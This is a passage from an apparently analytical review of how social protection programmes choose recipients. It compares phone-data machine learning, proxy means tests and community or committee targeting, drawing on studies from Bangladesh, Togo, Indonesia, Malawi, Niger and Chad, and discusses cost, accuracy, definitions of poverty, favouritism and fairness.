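Under this formula, the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the cube of consumption. If one person consumes half as much as another, an extra dollar counts eight times as much for the poorer person, compared with twice as much under the logarithm discussed earlier.

Screening 100,000 households cost about $178,000 with the proxy means test and $47,000 with phone data. The saving would have raised each payment only from $229 to $236, too little to make up for so many more targeting mistakes.

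Aiken and colleagues repeated the calculation for Togo and got a different result. A budget of the same size had to cover screening 207,000 households, and phone data were closer in accuracy to the proxy means test. Phone targeting achieved 68.1% of the possible gain and the proxy means test 65.7%. The paper puts the cost of an interview in Togo at 4 dollars, but its total of 311,650 dollars for the proxy means test matches a cost of 1.25 dollars. At 4 dollars, the advantage of phone targeting would have been larger.

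The better buy therefore depends mainly on a programme's budget per household screened. When that is large, interviews use up only a small part of it. Phone data become the better buy below these amounts:

| Accuracy as measured in | If an interview costs $1.25 | If an interview costs $4.00 |
|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | $4 per household screened | $15 |
| Togo | $31 | $51 |

The median cost in published studies is four dollars. Bangladesh has about 41 million households. Using the Bangladeshi accuracy figures, a programme that screened every household should use phone data if its budget is below roughly 164 million dollars at the lower interview cost, or 615 million at the higher one. Government cash programmes there typically have budgets of 10 to 300 million dollars.

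The researchers also compared the two higher-cost thresholds with the cash assistance budgets of 95 countries. By either threshold, the proxy means test is better value in 66 countries and phone data are better value in ten. In the other 19, the result depends on whether phone data work as well as in Togo or as poorly as in Bangladesh. The Togo thresholds probably favor phone data too much, because that sample included only households whose phone numbers matched the companies' records. The Bangladesh analysis kept unmatched households and ranked them last.

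These estimates are for a programme that screens people once and pays them soon afterwards. Reusing interviews for several years would spread their cost, but Aiken and colleagues cite an estimate that a proxy means test loses nine percentage points of accuracy each year as its data age.

The thresholds also depend on the choice of σ, which is a value judgement. When σ is low, paying a better-off household by mistake reduces welfare only slightly, and the methods differ less. When σ is very high, the proxy means test does better than phone data even in Togo, because missing the poorest households outweighs the cost of interviews.

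### Better data, more recipients or larger payments

A ministry with extra money can spend it on screening more households, paying more recipients or making larger payments. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues calculate the highest welfare a programme can reach under each combination of data, number of recipients and payment size, and call the result a welfare surface. Their Ethiopian simulation uses a 2015 survey of 4,694 households. An interview costs 13 dollars and a payment is 100 dollars a year, both adjusted for local prices. The programme starts with data on 20% of households and pays 5%.

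Suppose the programme can either interview or pay a few more households. Paying one more costs 100/13, or about 7.7 times as much as interviewing one more. At the best mix of the two,

(welfare gain from paying slightly more households) / (welfare gain from interviewing slightly more) = 100/13.

The programme should move money from interviews to payments if the ratio on the left is higher, and from payments to interviews if it is lower.

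When the goal is to reach as many households below the poverty line as possible, the starting programme already has about the right mix. Paying more households does far more good than interviewing more, but its higher price cancels the advantage, so a growing programme should expand both together. With the same survey and prices, but using the welfare formula above with σ = 3, the programme has too few interviews, and much of any initial budget should go to data. This formula, unlike the headcount, depends on which poor households the programme finds.

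Payment size complicates this further. With data coverage fixed at 20% and the same welfare formula, the starting programme would do more good by making larger payments to fewer households. As the budget grows, the best plan switches abruptly from large payments for a few households to small payments for many. This abrupt switch disappears when the planner can also buy more data.

The Ethiopian case varies the number of households with data, but not the amount of data on each. The paper examines richer data only in a second case, on German job seekers at risk of long-term unemployment. Most of the benefit in that case came from records of a person's past dealings with the employment agency, and further records added little.

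### Judging a poverty map by the areas it selects

Researchers usually score a poverty map by its average error across all areas. A map can do well on that measure by separating rich areas from middling ones, which does not help a programme that pays only in the poorest areas. *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps Using Mobile Phone and Satellite Data* (Algama, Chandana and colleagues, 2026) instead fixes a budget and counts how many of the poorest areas the map selects.

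Researchers tested poverty maps of 13,985 small divisions in Sri Lanka against an index of belongings and housing from the 2012 census. When the budget covered a quarter of the divisions, selecting them with the best models reached 83% of the poorest quarter, compared with 45% when selecting by brightness at night. Recall (the share of the poorest divisions identified) was 4.1 percentage points higher when the researchers split divisions at random between training and testing than when they held out whole districts. A random split lets a model partly infer a division's poverty from neighbouring divisions in the training data. Errors were about 11% larger in divisions that differed sharply from their neighbours, such as a poor pocket in a prosperous area.

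The index is an imperfect measure of consumption poverty. Among the 331 larger divisions where the researchers could compare it with official consumption-based estimates, it identified only 17 of the 25 poorest by consumption, so even a map that reproduced the index perfectly would miss eight. Their map recovered 86% of the 25 poorest by the index, but they do not report how many of the 25 poorest by consumption it found.

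### Choices that better prediction leaves open

A model that relies on phone records cannot rank people who don't use phones. In rural Togo, 71% of men and 33% of women owned a phone in 2018–2019. Togolese households that gave surveyors no phone number consumed $1.75 per person a day, compared with $2.56 for households that gave one. Checks of the Togo model found that it did not systematically exclude poor women or particular ethnic groups by mistake, but these checks covered only people with phone records. In Bangladesh, only 4% of surveyed households had no phone, and they were no poorer than the rest.

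A programme still has to rank households without data. The Bangladesh analysis placed them last, as if they were the richest in the district. The main Ethiopian simulation assigned them the average predicted consumption. A ministry could also interview them in person and pay for the interviews with money meant for transfers. Data can show how poor these households are, but the ministry must decide how much to spend on including them.

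Machine learning also makes scores harder to explain. With a simpler score, an official can tell an applicant that a tiled floor and a motorbike raised hers. A model with hundreds of trees and over a thousand features gives the official no comparable explanation, and the applicant has nothing to correct if she appeals. This opacity may make it harder for people to manipulate their scores by changing how they use their phones. But Pritadrajati (2026), in *Can better poverty prediction lead to better social protection?*, points out that people who don't know what counts may also turn down opportunities for fear of losing future aid, and that researchers know little about which effect is stronger. The commentary, from November 2026, still draws its machine-learning cases from Togo and Bangladesh.

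In the Bangladeshi villages that experienced both methods, residents were 35 percentage points more likely to call the community process fair than the phone-based one. This is weak evidence about algorithms themselves, because the phone-based programme came with almost no explanation and paid about 300 dollars, compared with 9 under the community process. The researchers also did not assign the methods at random.

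The Bangladesh study had strict privacy rules. Phone company staff ran the researchers' code and handed over only the calculated features, so the researchers, the charity and the government never saw identifiable call records. Every household in the analysis had agreed to take part. A working programme, however, must score everyone who might qualify and link each score to a phone number in order to pay. In Togo, survey respondents consented to having their records matched, and the researchers then used a model to estimate the consumption of roughly five million subscribers. They replaced phone numbers with codes, but acknowledge that outsiders can often re-identify some of the people in such data. A government may reasonably accept that risk during a lockdown but reject it for a permanent register.

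Finally, the choice of training labels sets the goal of the targeting. A model trained on consumption identifies people with low consumption, even when a ministry cares more about hunger or a sudden loss of work. Researchers could train the same software on other labels, including people's own judgements about who should come first, but phone records don't predict every label equally well. In the four-country study, Aiken and colleagues found correlations of 0.04 to 0.17 for food security and close to zero for income. A ministry that adopts phone targeting because it is cheap may therefore end up ranking people by long-term wealth, which the records predict best.

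## Do villagers and formulas disagree about facts or about what poverty is?

The Bangladeshi residents identified fewer of the lowest-consumption households than a formula did, but nobody had asked them to look for low consumption. When a village's list differs from the official one, the villagers may be wrong about how their neighbours live, or they may define poverty differently.

Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2012), in *Targeting the Poor*, describe an Indonesian experiment that helps to separate these explanations. They ran it with the national statistics bureau in 2008–2009, after a cash programme for 19.2 million households. The World Bank estimated that this programme had missed 47% of the poor and paid 45% of its money to households that weren't poor. Residents protested and more than 2,000 village officials refused to take part, so the government cared about acceptance as well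 as accuracy.

### Three methods in 640 neighbourhoods

The experiment covered 640 neighbourhoods in three provinces, averaging 54 households each. The researchers randomly assigned 209 of them to a proxy means test, 214 to community targeting and 217 to a hybrid method. The government set each neighbourhood's quota in advance, at about 30% of households on average. Each selected household received a single payment of about 3 dollars, slightly more than a day's wage for a labourer.

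For the proxy means test, enumerators visited every household and recorded 49 traits. The district formulas had an average R² of 0.48.

In the community villages, a facilitator invited people door to door, and 45% of households came to the meeting. After a short discussion of what distinguishes poor households from better-off ones, the facilitator hung a string across the room, with one end for the poorest household and the other for the richest. He held up cards with the names of two households, asked which was better off, and pinned them to the string in that order. He placed each remaining card by comparing it with those already there. Once ten cards were up, he began each comparison at the middle of the string, which saved time. The ranking took 1.7 hours on average, and the residents usually reached a consensus. Nobody in the room knew the quota, so nobody could tell exactly how far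 up the ranking the payments would go.

The hybrid villages held the same meeting, but the facilitator announced that officials would check the lowest-ranked households. Enumerators then visited one and a half times as many households as the quota allowed, and the formula determined which of them qualified.

The researchers also varied the meetings at random. In half of the community and hybrid villages, the neighbourhood head invited no more than seven people, mostly local leaders such as teachers and religious figures. Half of the meetings took place in the evening, when working men could come, and half during the day, when more women could. In half of the meetings, participants began by naming the ten poorest households. The cards came up in random order so that the researchers could check whether rankings got worse as people tired.

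Community targeting cost 65 dollars per village, the proxy means test 146 and the hybrid 166. Counting the value of residents' time raises these figures to 110, 153 and 213 dollars. If a programme repeated the selection every year, administration would cost about 30 cents a month per recipient for community targeting and 70 cents for the proxy means test. Both are small next to the 10 dollars a month that the national programme paid.

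A survey company measured the consumption of 5,756 households, about nine in each neighbourhood, before anyone mentioned the experiment. Its interviewers also asked each respondent to privately rank the other surveyed households and to place their own household on a six-step ladder from poorest to richest.

### Three more errors in every hundred households

The researchers counted a household as poor if it consumed less than about $2 per person a day, adjusted for local prices. They divided poor households into the very poor and the near-poor, two groups of similar size, and divided the rest into a middle group and the rich. In the table, the error rates for the other methods are the formula's error rates plus the estimated differences between methods.

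| Share of each group that a method misclassified | Formula | Community | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| All households | 30% | 33% | 33% |
| Very poor, left out | 48% | 47% | 47% |
| Near-poor, left out | 55% | 60% | 58% |
| Middle group, paid | 23% | 30% | 28% |
| Rich, paid | 13% | 16% | 15% |

About 35% of the surveyed households were poor, so a lottery for the same number of places would have misclassified about 44% of all households. All three methods did better. The three-point gap in error rates between the formula and the other methods is significant only at the 10% level, and it comes mostly from households near the poverty line. Community targeting was 6.7 percentage points more likely to pay a household in the middle group, but it reached the very poor at least as well as the formula did.

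The researchers then simulated monthly payments as large as those of the national programme. The share of poor people fell from 33.9% to 31.5% with the formula and to 32.0% with either of the other methods. The share of very poor people, measured with a lower poverty line, fell from 15.6% to 14.0% with the formula and to 13.7% with community targeting. None of these differences between methods is statistically significant.

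However, the fixed quotas favoured community targeting. Residents can rank the households in their own neighbourhood, but they can't tell whether its poorest household is poorer than the poorest one in the next district. A formula can make that comparison, and Alatas and colleagues calculate that its advantage would have grown to about six points if the government had used it to give poorer neighbourhoods more places.

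### Complaints and requested changes

Residents were much happier with community targeting. Staff posted each list of recipients in public, next to a box for anonymous complaints. In Central Java, interviewers later asked three households per neighbourhood how they would change the list.

| Average per neighbourhood or respondent | Formula | Community | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints in the box | 1.7 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
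| Complaints to the neighbourhood head | 4.3 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Households a respondent would add | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Households a respondent would remove | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Heads who found the method appropriate | 57% | 94% | 76% |

The staff also had less trouble handing out the money in villages that used community targeting, and neighbourhood heads there were more willing to have it distributed at an open meeting. The hybrid was the most expensive method, but it was no more accurate than community targeting and satisfied ordinary residents no more than the formula did. Alatas and colleagues conclude that there is no case for the hybrid in this form.

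Residents were as satisfied when only a few leaders met as when the meeting was open to everyone, so their approval did not depend on attending. They may have liked knowing that local people had made the choice, or they may have agreed with the names on the list. The smaller number of requested changes supports the second explanation, but a later experiment with much larger payments supports it less. In that experiment, villagers again rated the community process higher, by about a quarter of a point on a four-point scale, but did not request significantly fewer changes to the list (Sumarto, Satriawan and colleagues, 2025, *Community Targeting at Scale*).

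### The case for a different idea of poverty

Alatas and colleagues argue that villagers chose differently from the formula mainly because they had a different idea of poverty. They compared each method's full ranking with four measures from the earlier survey, using rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Yardstick | Formula | Community | Hybrid |
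|---|---|---|---|
| Measured consumption | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Neighbours' private rankings | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Neighbourhood head's private ranking | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Households' ratings of themselves | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

The formula does better when poverty is measured by consumption, and community targeting does better on the other three measures. Villagers seem to widely share their view of poverty, because neither leaders-only meetings nor daytime meetings with more women changed how closely the results matched any of the four measures.

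The highest correlation, 0.75, is weaker evidence than it looks because the private rankings and the meeting both record the opinions of the same villagers, who would agree with each other even if they all made the same mistake. The households' self-ratings are better evidence, because people know their own circumstances. They correlated at 0.45 with the neighbours' rankings and only 0.26 with measured consumption. Some of that difference may come from errors in the consumption survey, which took place only once.

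The villagers also had some knowledge of consumption that the formula missed, though the evidence doesn't show that they had much. When two households had the same formula score but one was 10 percentile points higher in actual consumption, neighbours ranked that one 1.3 points higher on average.

To find out what else mattered to villagers, the researchers ran a regression of the form

*rank = constant + b₁ × log(consumption per person) + b₂ × log(household size) + b₃ × widow + …*

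The rank runs from 0 for the poorest household to 1 for the richest. Each coefficient gives the effect of one trait when consumption and the other traits are equal. The coefficient for widows in community villages was −0.108, so in a village of 100 households, a widow's household ranked about 11 places poorer than a similar household with the same consumption per person. For a trait measured in logarithms, such as household size, doubling the trait changes the rank by 0.69 times the coefficient. The coefficient for household size was 0.154, so a household with twice as many members ranked about 11 places richer. The next table converts the main coefficients into places.

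| Trait, with the others held equal | Community list | Formula list | Households' own ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the consumption per person | +14 | +9 | +6 |
| Twice as many members | +11 | −2* | +5 |
| Widow | −11 | +1* | −1* |
| Leaders and their relatives | +5 | +6 | +3 |
| All savings in a bank, rather than none | +10 | +12 | +5 |
| Head with primary schooling at most | −1* | −11 | −4 |

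*Positive numbers mean richer. An asterisk marks a difference from zero that is not statistically significant.*

Alatas and colleagues suggest that villagers ranked well-connected households as richer because these households can get help from relatives in bad times. They may be right, but the formula also ranked them as richer, by about the same amount, so being well connected does not explain why the two lists differ. The same is true of bank savings. Both traits may indicate long-term wealth that one consumption survey did not capture.

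The two lists do differ on household size. Consumption per person is calculated as if six people needed six times as much as one. Villagers appear to recognise that six people can share a roof and a stove, and large families agreed, rating themselves as better off than small ones with the same consumption per person. This disagreement is about how to measure living standards. Statisticians could reduce it while still measuring consumption, by dividing it by less than the full number of household members.

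The result for widows is harder to interpret. Neighbours ranked them far lower than the formula did, yet widows did not rate themselves as significantly poorer than other people with the same consumption. The coefficient would be the same whether neighbours were thinking of what a widow could earn in future, as Alatas and colleagues suggest, felt that she deserved help, or underestimated her consumption.

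The evidence on schooling gives only limited support to the idea that villagers rank by earning capacity. In private, villagers ranked households whose head had little schooling about three places lower than other households with the same consumption, but the rankings made at meetings showed no clear adjustment for schooling. Alatas and colleagues also acknowledge that villagers may have used schooling as a visible clue to consumption and given it too much weight.

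### Fatigue and missing knowledge

Fatigue could have caused the extra errors even if villagers had the same idea of poverty as the formula. In community villages, the estimated error rate was 5.6 percentage points lower for the first card than for the last. If errors rose steadily between the two, the average error rate was about 2.8 points higher than the rate for the first card, which is almost the whole three-point gap between community targeting and the formula. However, the estimate is imprecise (p = 0.11), and the hybrid villages had a similar gap without any sign of fatigue. Fatigue also can't explain why the community lists matched private opinions so much better than the formula did.

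A more serious alternative explanation is that villagers may not know how much their neighbors consume. The facilitators asked which household was better off, not which consumed more, so the experiment could not show how well villagers could rank households by consumption. Trachtman, Permana and Sahadewo (2025), in *How much do our neighbors really know?*, asked villagers in Central Java to rank households by consumption.

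Trachtman's *Are our neighbors really that nosy?* describes a study of 300 families in ten farming communities of 50 to 70 households. Shown the names of 20 families from their community, participants said they knew 13 of them very well on average. Each participant then ranked the same ten families four times. The first ranking was from poorest to richest, by any standard they liked, and they knew that some of the families at the bottom would receive a dollar. The other three were by weekly food spending per person, need for extra money, and assets, and participants earned more the closer these rankings came to the survey data.

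Even with money at stake, participants did poorly on all three specified measures, and worse on food spending and need than on assets. They knew even less about sudden misfortunes. They said they did not know in 43% of cases when asked whether a family had recently suffered one, such as a bad harvest or a death. Their other answers were no more accurate than random guesses.

The villagers' choices of whom to help correlated at 0.89 with their own rankings by assets, and they often justified those choices by how much land a family owned. They may believe that land makes a family well off, or they may use it because they can see a neighbour's field but not her food budget. The poor results on the food spending task make the second explanation more plausible than the 2012 study suggests. They also weaken a common argument for community targeting, that neighbours can spot sudden losses that a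 formula misses.

The consumption figures in this study also came from a survey, and any survey errors make villagers look less informed than they are. Each participant also worked alone, while a meeting can combine what several people know. Another study by Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, covering about 600 Indonesian communities, found that community targeting has a greater advantage in villages whose social networks spread information better. Lack of knowledge must therefore cause some of the errors in villages where information spreads less well.

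Evidence from elsewhere is more favourable to local knowledge. Basurto, Dupas and Robinson (2020) report in *Decentralization and efficiency of subsidy targeting* that village chiefs in Malawi were more likely to give food aid to households that had recently suffered a drought or flood. In Indonesia's national cash programme during the Covid-19 pandemic, villages chose more than 8 million households to receive money. Sumarto and colleagues found that households with a sick member were somewhat more likely to receive it than others with the same consumption. Villagers may know about some kinds of misfortune and not others.

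### Larger payments and local leaders

Villagers could also make choices that they would not defend in public, such as paying a leader's cousin. The 2012 experiment found no sign of such elite capture, and leaders-only meetings made no more errors than open ones. Leaders and their relatives were about seven percentage points less likely to be on the list in community villages than in formula villages, and leaders-only meetings appeared to reverse only part of this difference. But the experiment involved a single payment of 3 dollars, and few leaders would risk their reputation for that amount.

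Sumarto and colleagues describe a later experiment with much higher stakes. In 2010–2011, the government randomly assigned villages to choose recipients for its main family grant by either a proxy means test or community meetings. The grant was worth almost 1,000 dollars over six years and went to only about 6% of households. J-PAL reports that leaders and their relatives were no more likely than others to receive it, even where leaders drew up the list in private.

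Community targeting also favoured poorer households about as strongly as before. Sumarto and colleagues found that a household with twice the consumption of another had 59% lower odds of selection (the probability of being selected divided by the probability of being passed over) in the 3-dollar experiment and 68% lower odds in the high-stakes one. Recipients chosen by the community again ranked about six percentile points lower in their neighbours' private rankings than recipients chosen by the formula. With consumption and other traits held constant, a widow's odds were about 2.2 times those of other households in the first experiment and 1.7 times in the second, though the second estimate is less certain.

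The second experiment is an imperfect test of temptation because officials began the meetings by showing residents a list of households that the formula had selected, enough to fill about three-quarters of the places. Residents could add and remove names, but a leader who wanted to add a cousin had to do so in front of people who had seen the original list, or at least in front of the other leaders.

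Favouritism does exist in some Indonesian programmes. In *Does Elite Capture Matter?*, Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2013) find that leaders who hold formal office get benefits more often than other villagers, whereas informal leaders get them less often. But formal leaders and their relatives make up at most 15% of the population, are at most about eight percentage points more likely to receive benefits, and are only 9% richer than other people. Eliminating this favouritism entirely would therefore raise the programmes' welfare gains by less than 1%.

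Malawi is a harder test, because its chiefs inherit their position, face little oversight and help to distribute valuable aid every year. A full package of subsidised fertiliser and seed was worth about 90 dollars, in villages where people spent less than 10 dollars a month each. Basurto and colleagues surveyed 1,559 households in 61 villages and found that chiefs' relatives were about 11 percentage points more likely to receive food aid than similar households. The preference was weaker for fertiliser. The researchers approximate the cost of such favouritism by multiplying three numbers:

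(relatives' share of households) × (their proportional advantage in getting aid) × (how much richer they are)

For food aid, this gives 0.27 × 0.19 × 0.053, or about 0.003, so recipients consumed 0.3% more on average than they would have without favouritism. Even this may be too high, because the survey suggests that relatives were, if anything, slightly poorer than other villagers. The calculation measures only how well off the recipients are, so it leaves out the unfairness to an equally poor family that lost its place because it wasn't related to the chief.

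### Fertiliser for the better farmers

Basurto and colleagues also show that pursuing a different goal can look like incompetence. They measured need by spending per person on foods that households usually buy, such as vegetables, meat and sugar. They compared the chiefs' choices in 2012 with selection by a formula and by lottery, keeping the number of recipients in each village the same. Because households often shared packages, the figures count everyone who received part of one.

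| Households that received aid in place of needier ones, as share of all households | Chiefs | Formula | Lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 15.1% | 13.7% | 16.2% |
| Fertiliser and seed | 14.4% | 10.9% | 12.9% |

By this measure, the chiefs did slightly better than chance with food and no better than chance with fertiliser. But their mean squared error, which counts large mistakes much more heavily than small ones, was less than half the lottery's for both kinds of aid, though still about twice the formula's. Most of their mistakes involved households close to the cut-off.

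Chiefs may have been worse at getting fertiliser to the needy because they also cared about the harvest. The researchers asked roughly a third of the households how much they could grow with and without fertiliser. Farmers who expected larger gains received more subsidised fertiliser but no more food, so chiefs were not just favouring them in general. A formula that predicts poverty would not have given these farmers more of either.

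The pattern was much stronger in villages where households often gave each other food or money. In such a village, a poor widow who can't farm intensively may eat better if the fertiliser goes to a productive neighbour who shares the harvest. The evidence is limited because farmers reported their own expected gains, and did so in 2014, after the chiefs had chosen. The official guidelines also told the chiefs to help poor farmers, not to pursue this goal, and the chiefs themselves named need as their main criterion.

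### What counts as an error

An error rate measures how far a list departs from a given definition of poverty, so changing the definition can change which list looks more accurate. The Indonesian formula looks more accurate if poverty means low consumption per person, and the community list looks more accurate if poverty means what villagers say it does. Neither result shows which definition a programme should use.

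Asking what villagers would do after learning the facts helps distinguish a mistake from a different goal. Suppose a facilitator shows a meeting that a widow consumes more than the young family next door. If the residents move her card towards the rich end, the original ranking was a mistake. If they leave it where it is because she can no longer earn, they have a different goal. A chief who favours a cousin while claiming to help the neediest fits neither case, because he knows the facts and breaks a rule he claims to accept.

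Nobody ran this test in the 2012 experiment, but the evidence suggests that the different treatment of large households probably reflects a real disagreement about how to measure living standards. Some of the errors near the poverty line probably come from fatigue or lack of knowledge. The different treatment of widows could have either explanation. Alatas and colleagues are therefore right that villagers disagree with the formula partly because they have a different idea of poverty, but they may have underestimated how much of the disagreement comes from what villagers cannot see.

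They also doubt that the case for overruling villagers is strong enough, since the loss in poverty reduction was small and the gain in satisfaction was large. This judgement partly depends on who should decide how poverty is measured. A ministry spending national taxes may want families in similar circumstances to have the same chance of help wherever they live, and local definitions of poverty make that harder. Villagers may reply that the ministry's definition ignores things that matter in their lives.

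A ministry that accepts the villagers' definition of poverty still has a reason to separate their goals from their mistakes. If it fits a formula to their rankings instead of to consumption, for example, the formula will reproduce their mistakes along with their goals.

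## What makes people accept a list of recipients as fair?

Indonesian villagers complained far less about lists their neighbours drew up than about lists from a formula. A later experiment in Niger had nearly the opposite result. There, people who received nothing were more willing to see recipients chosen by a formula again than by a committee of neighbours.

### Three methods in Niger

Premand and Schnitzer worked with the government of Niger on a national programme that paid poor households 10,000 CFA francs (about 17 dollars) a month for two years. Each household received about 413 dollars in total. The experiment covered 318 villages in 18 rural districts, where about 85% of households were below the national poverty line. The programme could pay only about 40% of households, less than half the number that were poor.

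Enumerators first visited every household and recorded its traits on a two-page form, which the programme used to set a quota for each village. The researchers then randomly assigned 105 villages to a proxy means test, 104 to community targeting and 109 to a second formula designed to find households at risk of hunger. This formula predicted how varied and frequent a household's meals would be in the lean season, the months before the harvest. Humanitarian agencies often select people this way, because a family that consumes enough over the whole year can still run out of food in those months.

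In the community villages, an assembly chose three committees of five people each. One was made up of leaders, another of women who were not leaders, and the third of men and women who were not leaders. Each committee placed cards with household names on a red, yellow and green board, according to how well each household could meet its basic needs all year. The programme averaged the three rankings and paid the poorest households until it had filled the quota. Officials had already removed the roughly 7% of households with the highest formula scores, so this method also relied slightly on the proxy means test.

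In all 318 villages, staff read the final list aloud at a public assembly, where anyone could object.

### Who got the money, and what it did

| Households selected by each method | Proxy means test | Committees | Hunger formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly consumption per person (CFA francs) | 104,000 | 119,000 | 114,000 |
| Below the poverty line | 93% | 85% | 88% |
| Short of food after the harvest | 15% | 14% | 11% |
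| Very poor in their neighbours' private rankings | 59% | 62% | 52% |

Recipients chosen by the proxy means test consumed 13% less than those chosen by committees. The committees' recipients consumed about as much as the households the committees passed over, and 85% of both groups were poor. Measured by consumption, the committees did hardly better than a lottery. But their recipients had fewer belongings and animals, lower incomes and smaller food stocks than other households, so the committees weren't choosing at random.

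The hunger formula did not identify more households that were short of food, but this was not a fair test. Delays pushed the first survey back to the harvest and the following months, so Premand and Schnitzer could not observe who went hungry in the lean season.

The researchers also checked whether the same payments did more good under one method than another. After a few months, food stocks had grown more among recipients chosen by the proxy means test than among those chosen by committees, by 0.7 months' supply. After about a year, poverty had also fallen more in the proxy means test group, by 6.7 percentage points, although this difference is significant only at the 10% level. They found no clear differences in hunger, diet or average consumption.

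Better harvests in the proxy means test villages may explain part of the apparent benefit for food stocks. Among households that received nothing, stocks also grew by 0.5 months more in those villages than in the community villages. That difference could easily be due to chance, but it is more than two-thirds as large as the difference among recipients. Still, nothing in the evidence suggests that choosing poorer households made the money less effective.

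### Approval among people who got nothing

Three to five months after the payments began, interviewers asked 1,250 households in about half of the villages what they thought of the selection. Approval was high under every method. About 80% of people were very satisfied with the process, and about as many wanted the programme to use the same approach again.

Satisfaction depended far more on whether people had been paid than on how the programme had chosen recipients. In the community villages, 99% of recipients were very satisfied, compared with 65% of non-recipients. Opinions differed between methods mainly among non-recipients.

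| Opinions of non-recipients | Proxy means test | Committees | Hunger formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very satisfied with the process | 66% | 65% | 74% |
| Would use the same approach again | 75% | 65% | 79% |
| Believe a non-poor household got in | 47% | 31% | 41% |
| Believe a poor household missed out | 76% | 80% | 84% |

The second and third rows seem to conflict. Non-recipients in the proxy means test villages were 16 percentage points more likely than those in the community villages to think the list included someone who wasn't poor, yet they were also about 9 points more willing to repeat the method. They must have been judging something besides the list's accuracy.

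They had good reason to distrust the committees. Premand and Schnitzer compared committee members with other households that had similar consumption, belongings, food stocks and reputations for poverty. Members of the mixed committee were 24 percentage points more likely than such households to be on their own committee's list, and members of the leaders' committee were 16 points more likely. The women's committee showed no clear favouritism. Averaging the three rankings reduced the members' advantage to 12 points. Committee members' relatives had no significant advantage.

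Among residents, 48% said that committee members try to benefit themselves, and those who said so were 12 percentage points less likely to want committees again.

The committees also lacked information. Residents asked to rank other households in the village did not know the household in 27% of cases. Each committee was more likely to leave out a poor household if few people knew it. Averaging the committees' rankings solved this problem and reduced the share of eligible households left out from about 54% for a single committee to 42%. Premand and Schnitzer therefore recommend using several committees wherever a programme relies on neighbours.

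Each village experienced only one method, so these opinions do not directly compare methods. A woman who did not want committees used again may have wanted a formula, an open meeting, or any change that gave her another chance of getting on the list.

### Why Niger and Indonesia differ

The payments in Niger were worth over a hundred times as much as the 3 dollars in the first Indonesian experiment, so committee members had much more reason to cheat. *Targeting Social Assistance in Fragile Settings* (Abay, Berhane and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of money directly. It asked community leaders in 180 Ethiopian villages to divide a budget among households, and randomly varied whether the money was real and how large the budget was. Leaders favoured their connections more when the money was real and when the budget was larger.

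But payment size cannot be the whole explanation, because Indonesian villagers still rated the community process higher when the grant was worth almost $1,000.

The use of committees instead of an open meeting is also an incomplete explanation, because Indonesian residents were just as satisfied when a few leaders met on their own. Those leaders were no more likely than others to end up on the list, whereas members of the Nigerien committees were. People may accept a decision made in private as long as they don't think the people making it are favoring themselves.

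Another difference is how well the lists matched local opinion. In Indonesia, community lists agreed with neighbours' private rankings far better than the formula's lists did. In Niger, the proxy means test did about as well as the committees on this measure, so using it instead of the committees made the lists little worse even by villagers' own idea of poverty. One reason may be that nearly all Nigerien villagers were poor and lived in similar ways. The committees made more mistakes in less unequal villages, where the share of their recipients above the programme's consumption cut-off was 14 percentage points higher. People in those villages also seem to have preferred formulas more strongly, though the estimates are imprecise.

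Differences in who answered the questions probably explain little, because most people in the Indonesian neighbourhoods also received nothing. The most likely explanation combines visible self-dealing with the difficulty of ranking people who are almost equally poor. Premand and Schnitzer warn that any comparison between two such different countries is speculative.

The Ethiopian experiment also suggests that, when they can, leaders give many people a little rather than choose among them, perhaps because they have to live with anyone they leave out. When Abay and colleagues halved the budget, leaders reduced a household's chance of being paid by only 8 to 9 percentage points, but reduced the average payment by 43%. The committees in Niger could not spread the money this way because the programme had fixed both the quota and the payment.

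### When a list divides a village

A disputed list can do harm beyond the money it misdirects. Cameron and Shah (2014), in *Can Mistargeting Destroy Social Capital and Stimulate Crime?*, studied an Indonesian cash programme that paid many of the wrong households. They found that mistargeting increased crime within communities and reduced participation in community groups. This evidence is less clear than an experiment's because the targeting errors were not random. A village with weak or dishonest leaders, for example, might have both a bad list and more crime.

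*Targeting in Ultra-Poor Settings* (Schnitzer, Della Guardia and Lake, 2022) describes how such harm came about in a programme in Chad's Logone Occidental region that chose recipients with a proxy means test. More than 97% of households in the programme's villages were poor, and 40% received money. Some non-recipients punished recipients by buying goods from them on credit and refusing to pay, by no longer buying from them, or by charging them higher prices at the market. As a result, recipients who had used the money to start small businesses earned less from those businesses.

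The same villagers often gained from the programme. Recipients shared some of their money, rented land from their neighbours and helped to build classrooms. Sara, a non-recipient, told the researchers that she felt angry seeing recipients eat while her family went hungry next door. She also said, "This transfer helped everyone", because her business had picked up and she could pay for her son's schooling. In *Selective inclusion in cash transfer programs*, Della Guardia, Lake and Schnitzer attribute the hostility to jealousy and to doubts about whether recipients deserved the money more than anyone else.

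After the programme began, 85% of households in Logone Occidental said there had been a conflict between households in their community in the past year, compared with 40% in Bahr-el-Ghazal, another region with the same programme. These figures cannot show how much conflict the programme caused, because the two regions differ in many ways and the figures don't include earlier levels of conflict.

Schnitzer and colleagues report that in Niger, the share of households mentioning any conflict in their village dropped by 22 percentage points after payments began. The drop occurred under all three selection methods and among both recipients and non-recipients. But the study collected no data from villages outside the programme, so a good harvest or some other change could also explain the drop.

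Wider reviews have not found that cash transfers generally divide communities. *The unintended consequences of social transfer programs*, a systematic review of the quantitative evidence, reports mixed effects on relations among citizens and between citizens and the state. *Disentangling the Relationship Between Social Protection and Social Cohesion* cites focus groups in 70 Mexican communities, where transfers increased trust, and studies in Colombia, where recipients became more willing to cooperate with one another.

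Letting the community choose does not prevent resentment either. *Social acceptability and perceived impact of a community-led cash transfer programme* describes a scheme in Zimbabwe that most residents praised, but some who missed out could not understand why an equally poor neighbour had received help. When a programme pays 40 of 97 poor households, the other 57 can ask why a neighbour was chosen instead of them, whoever drew up the list.

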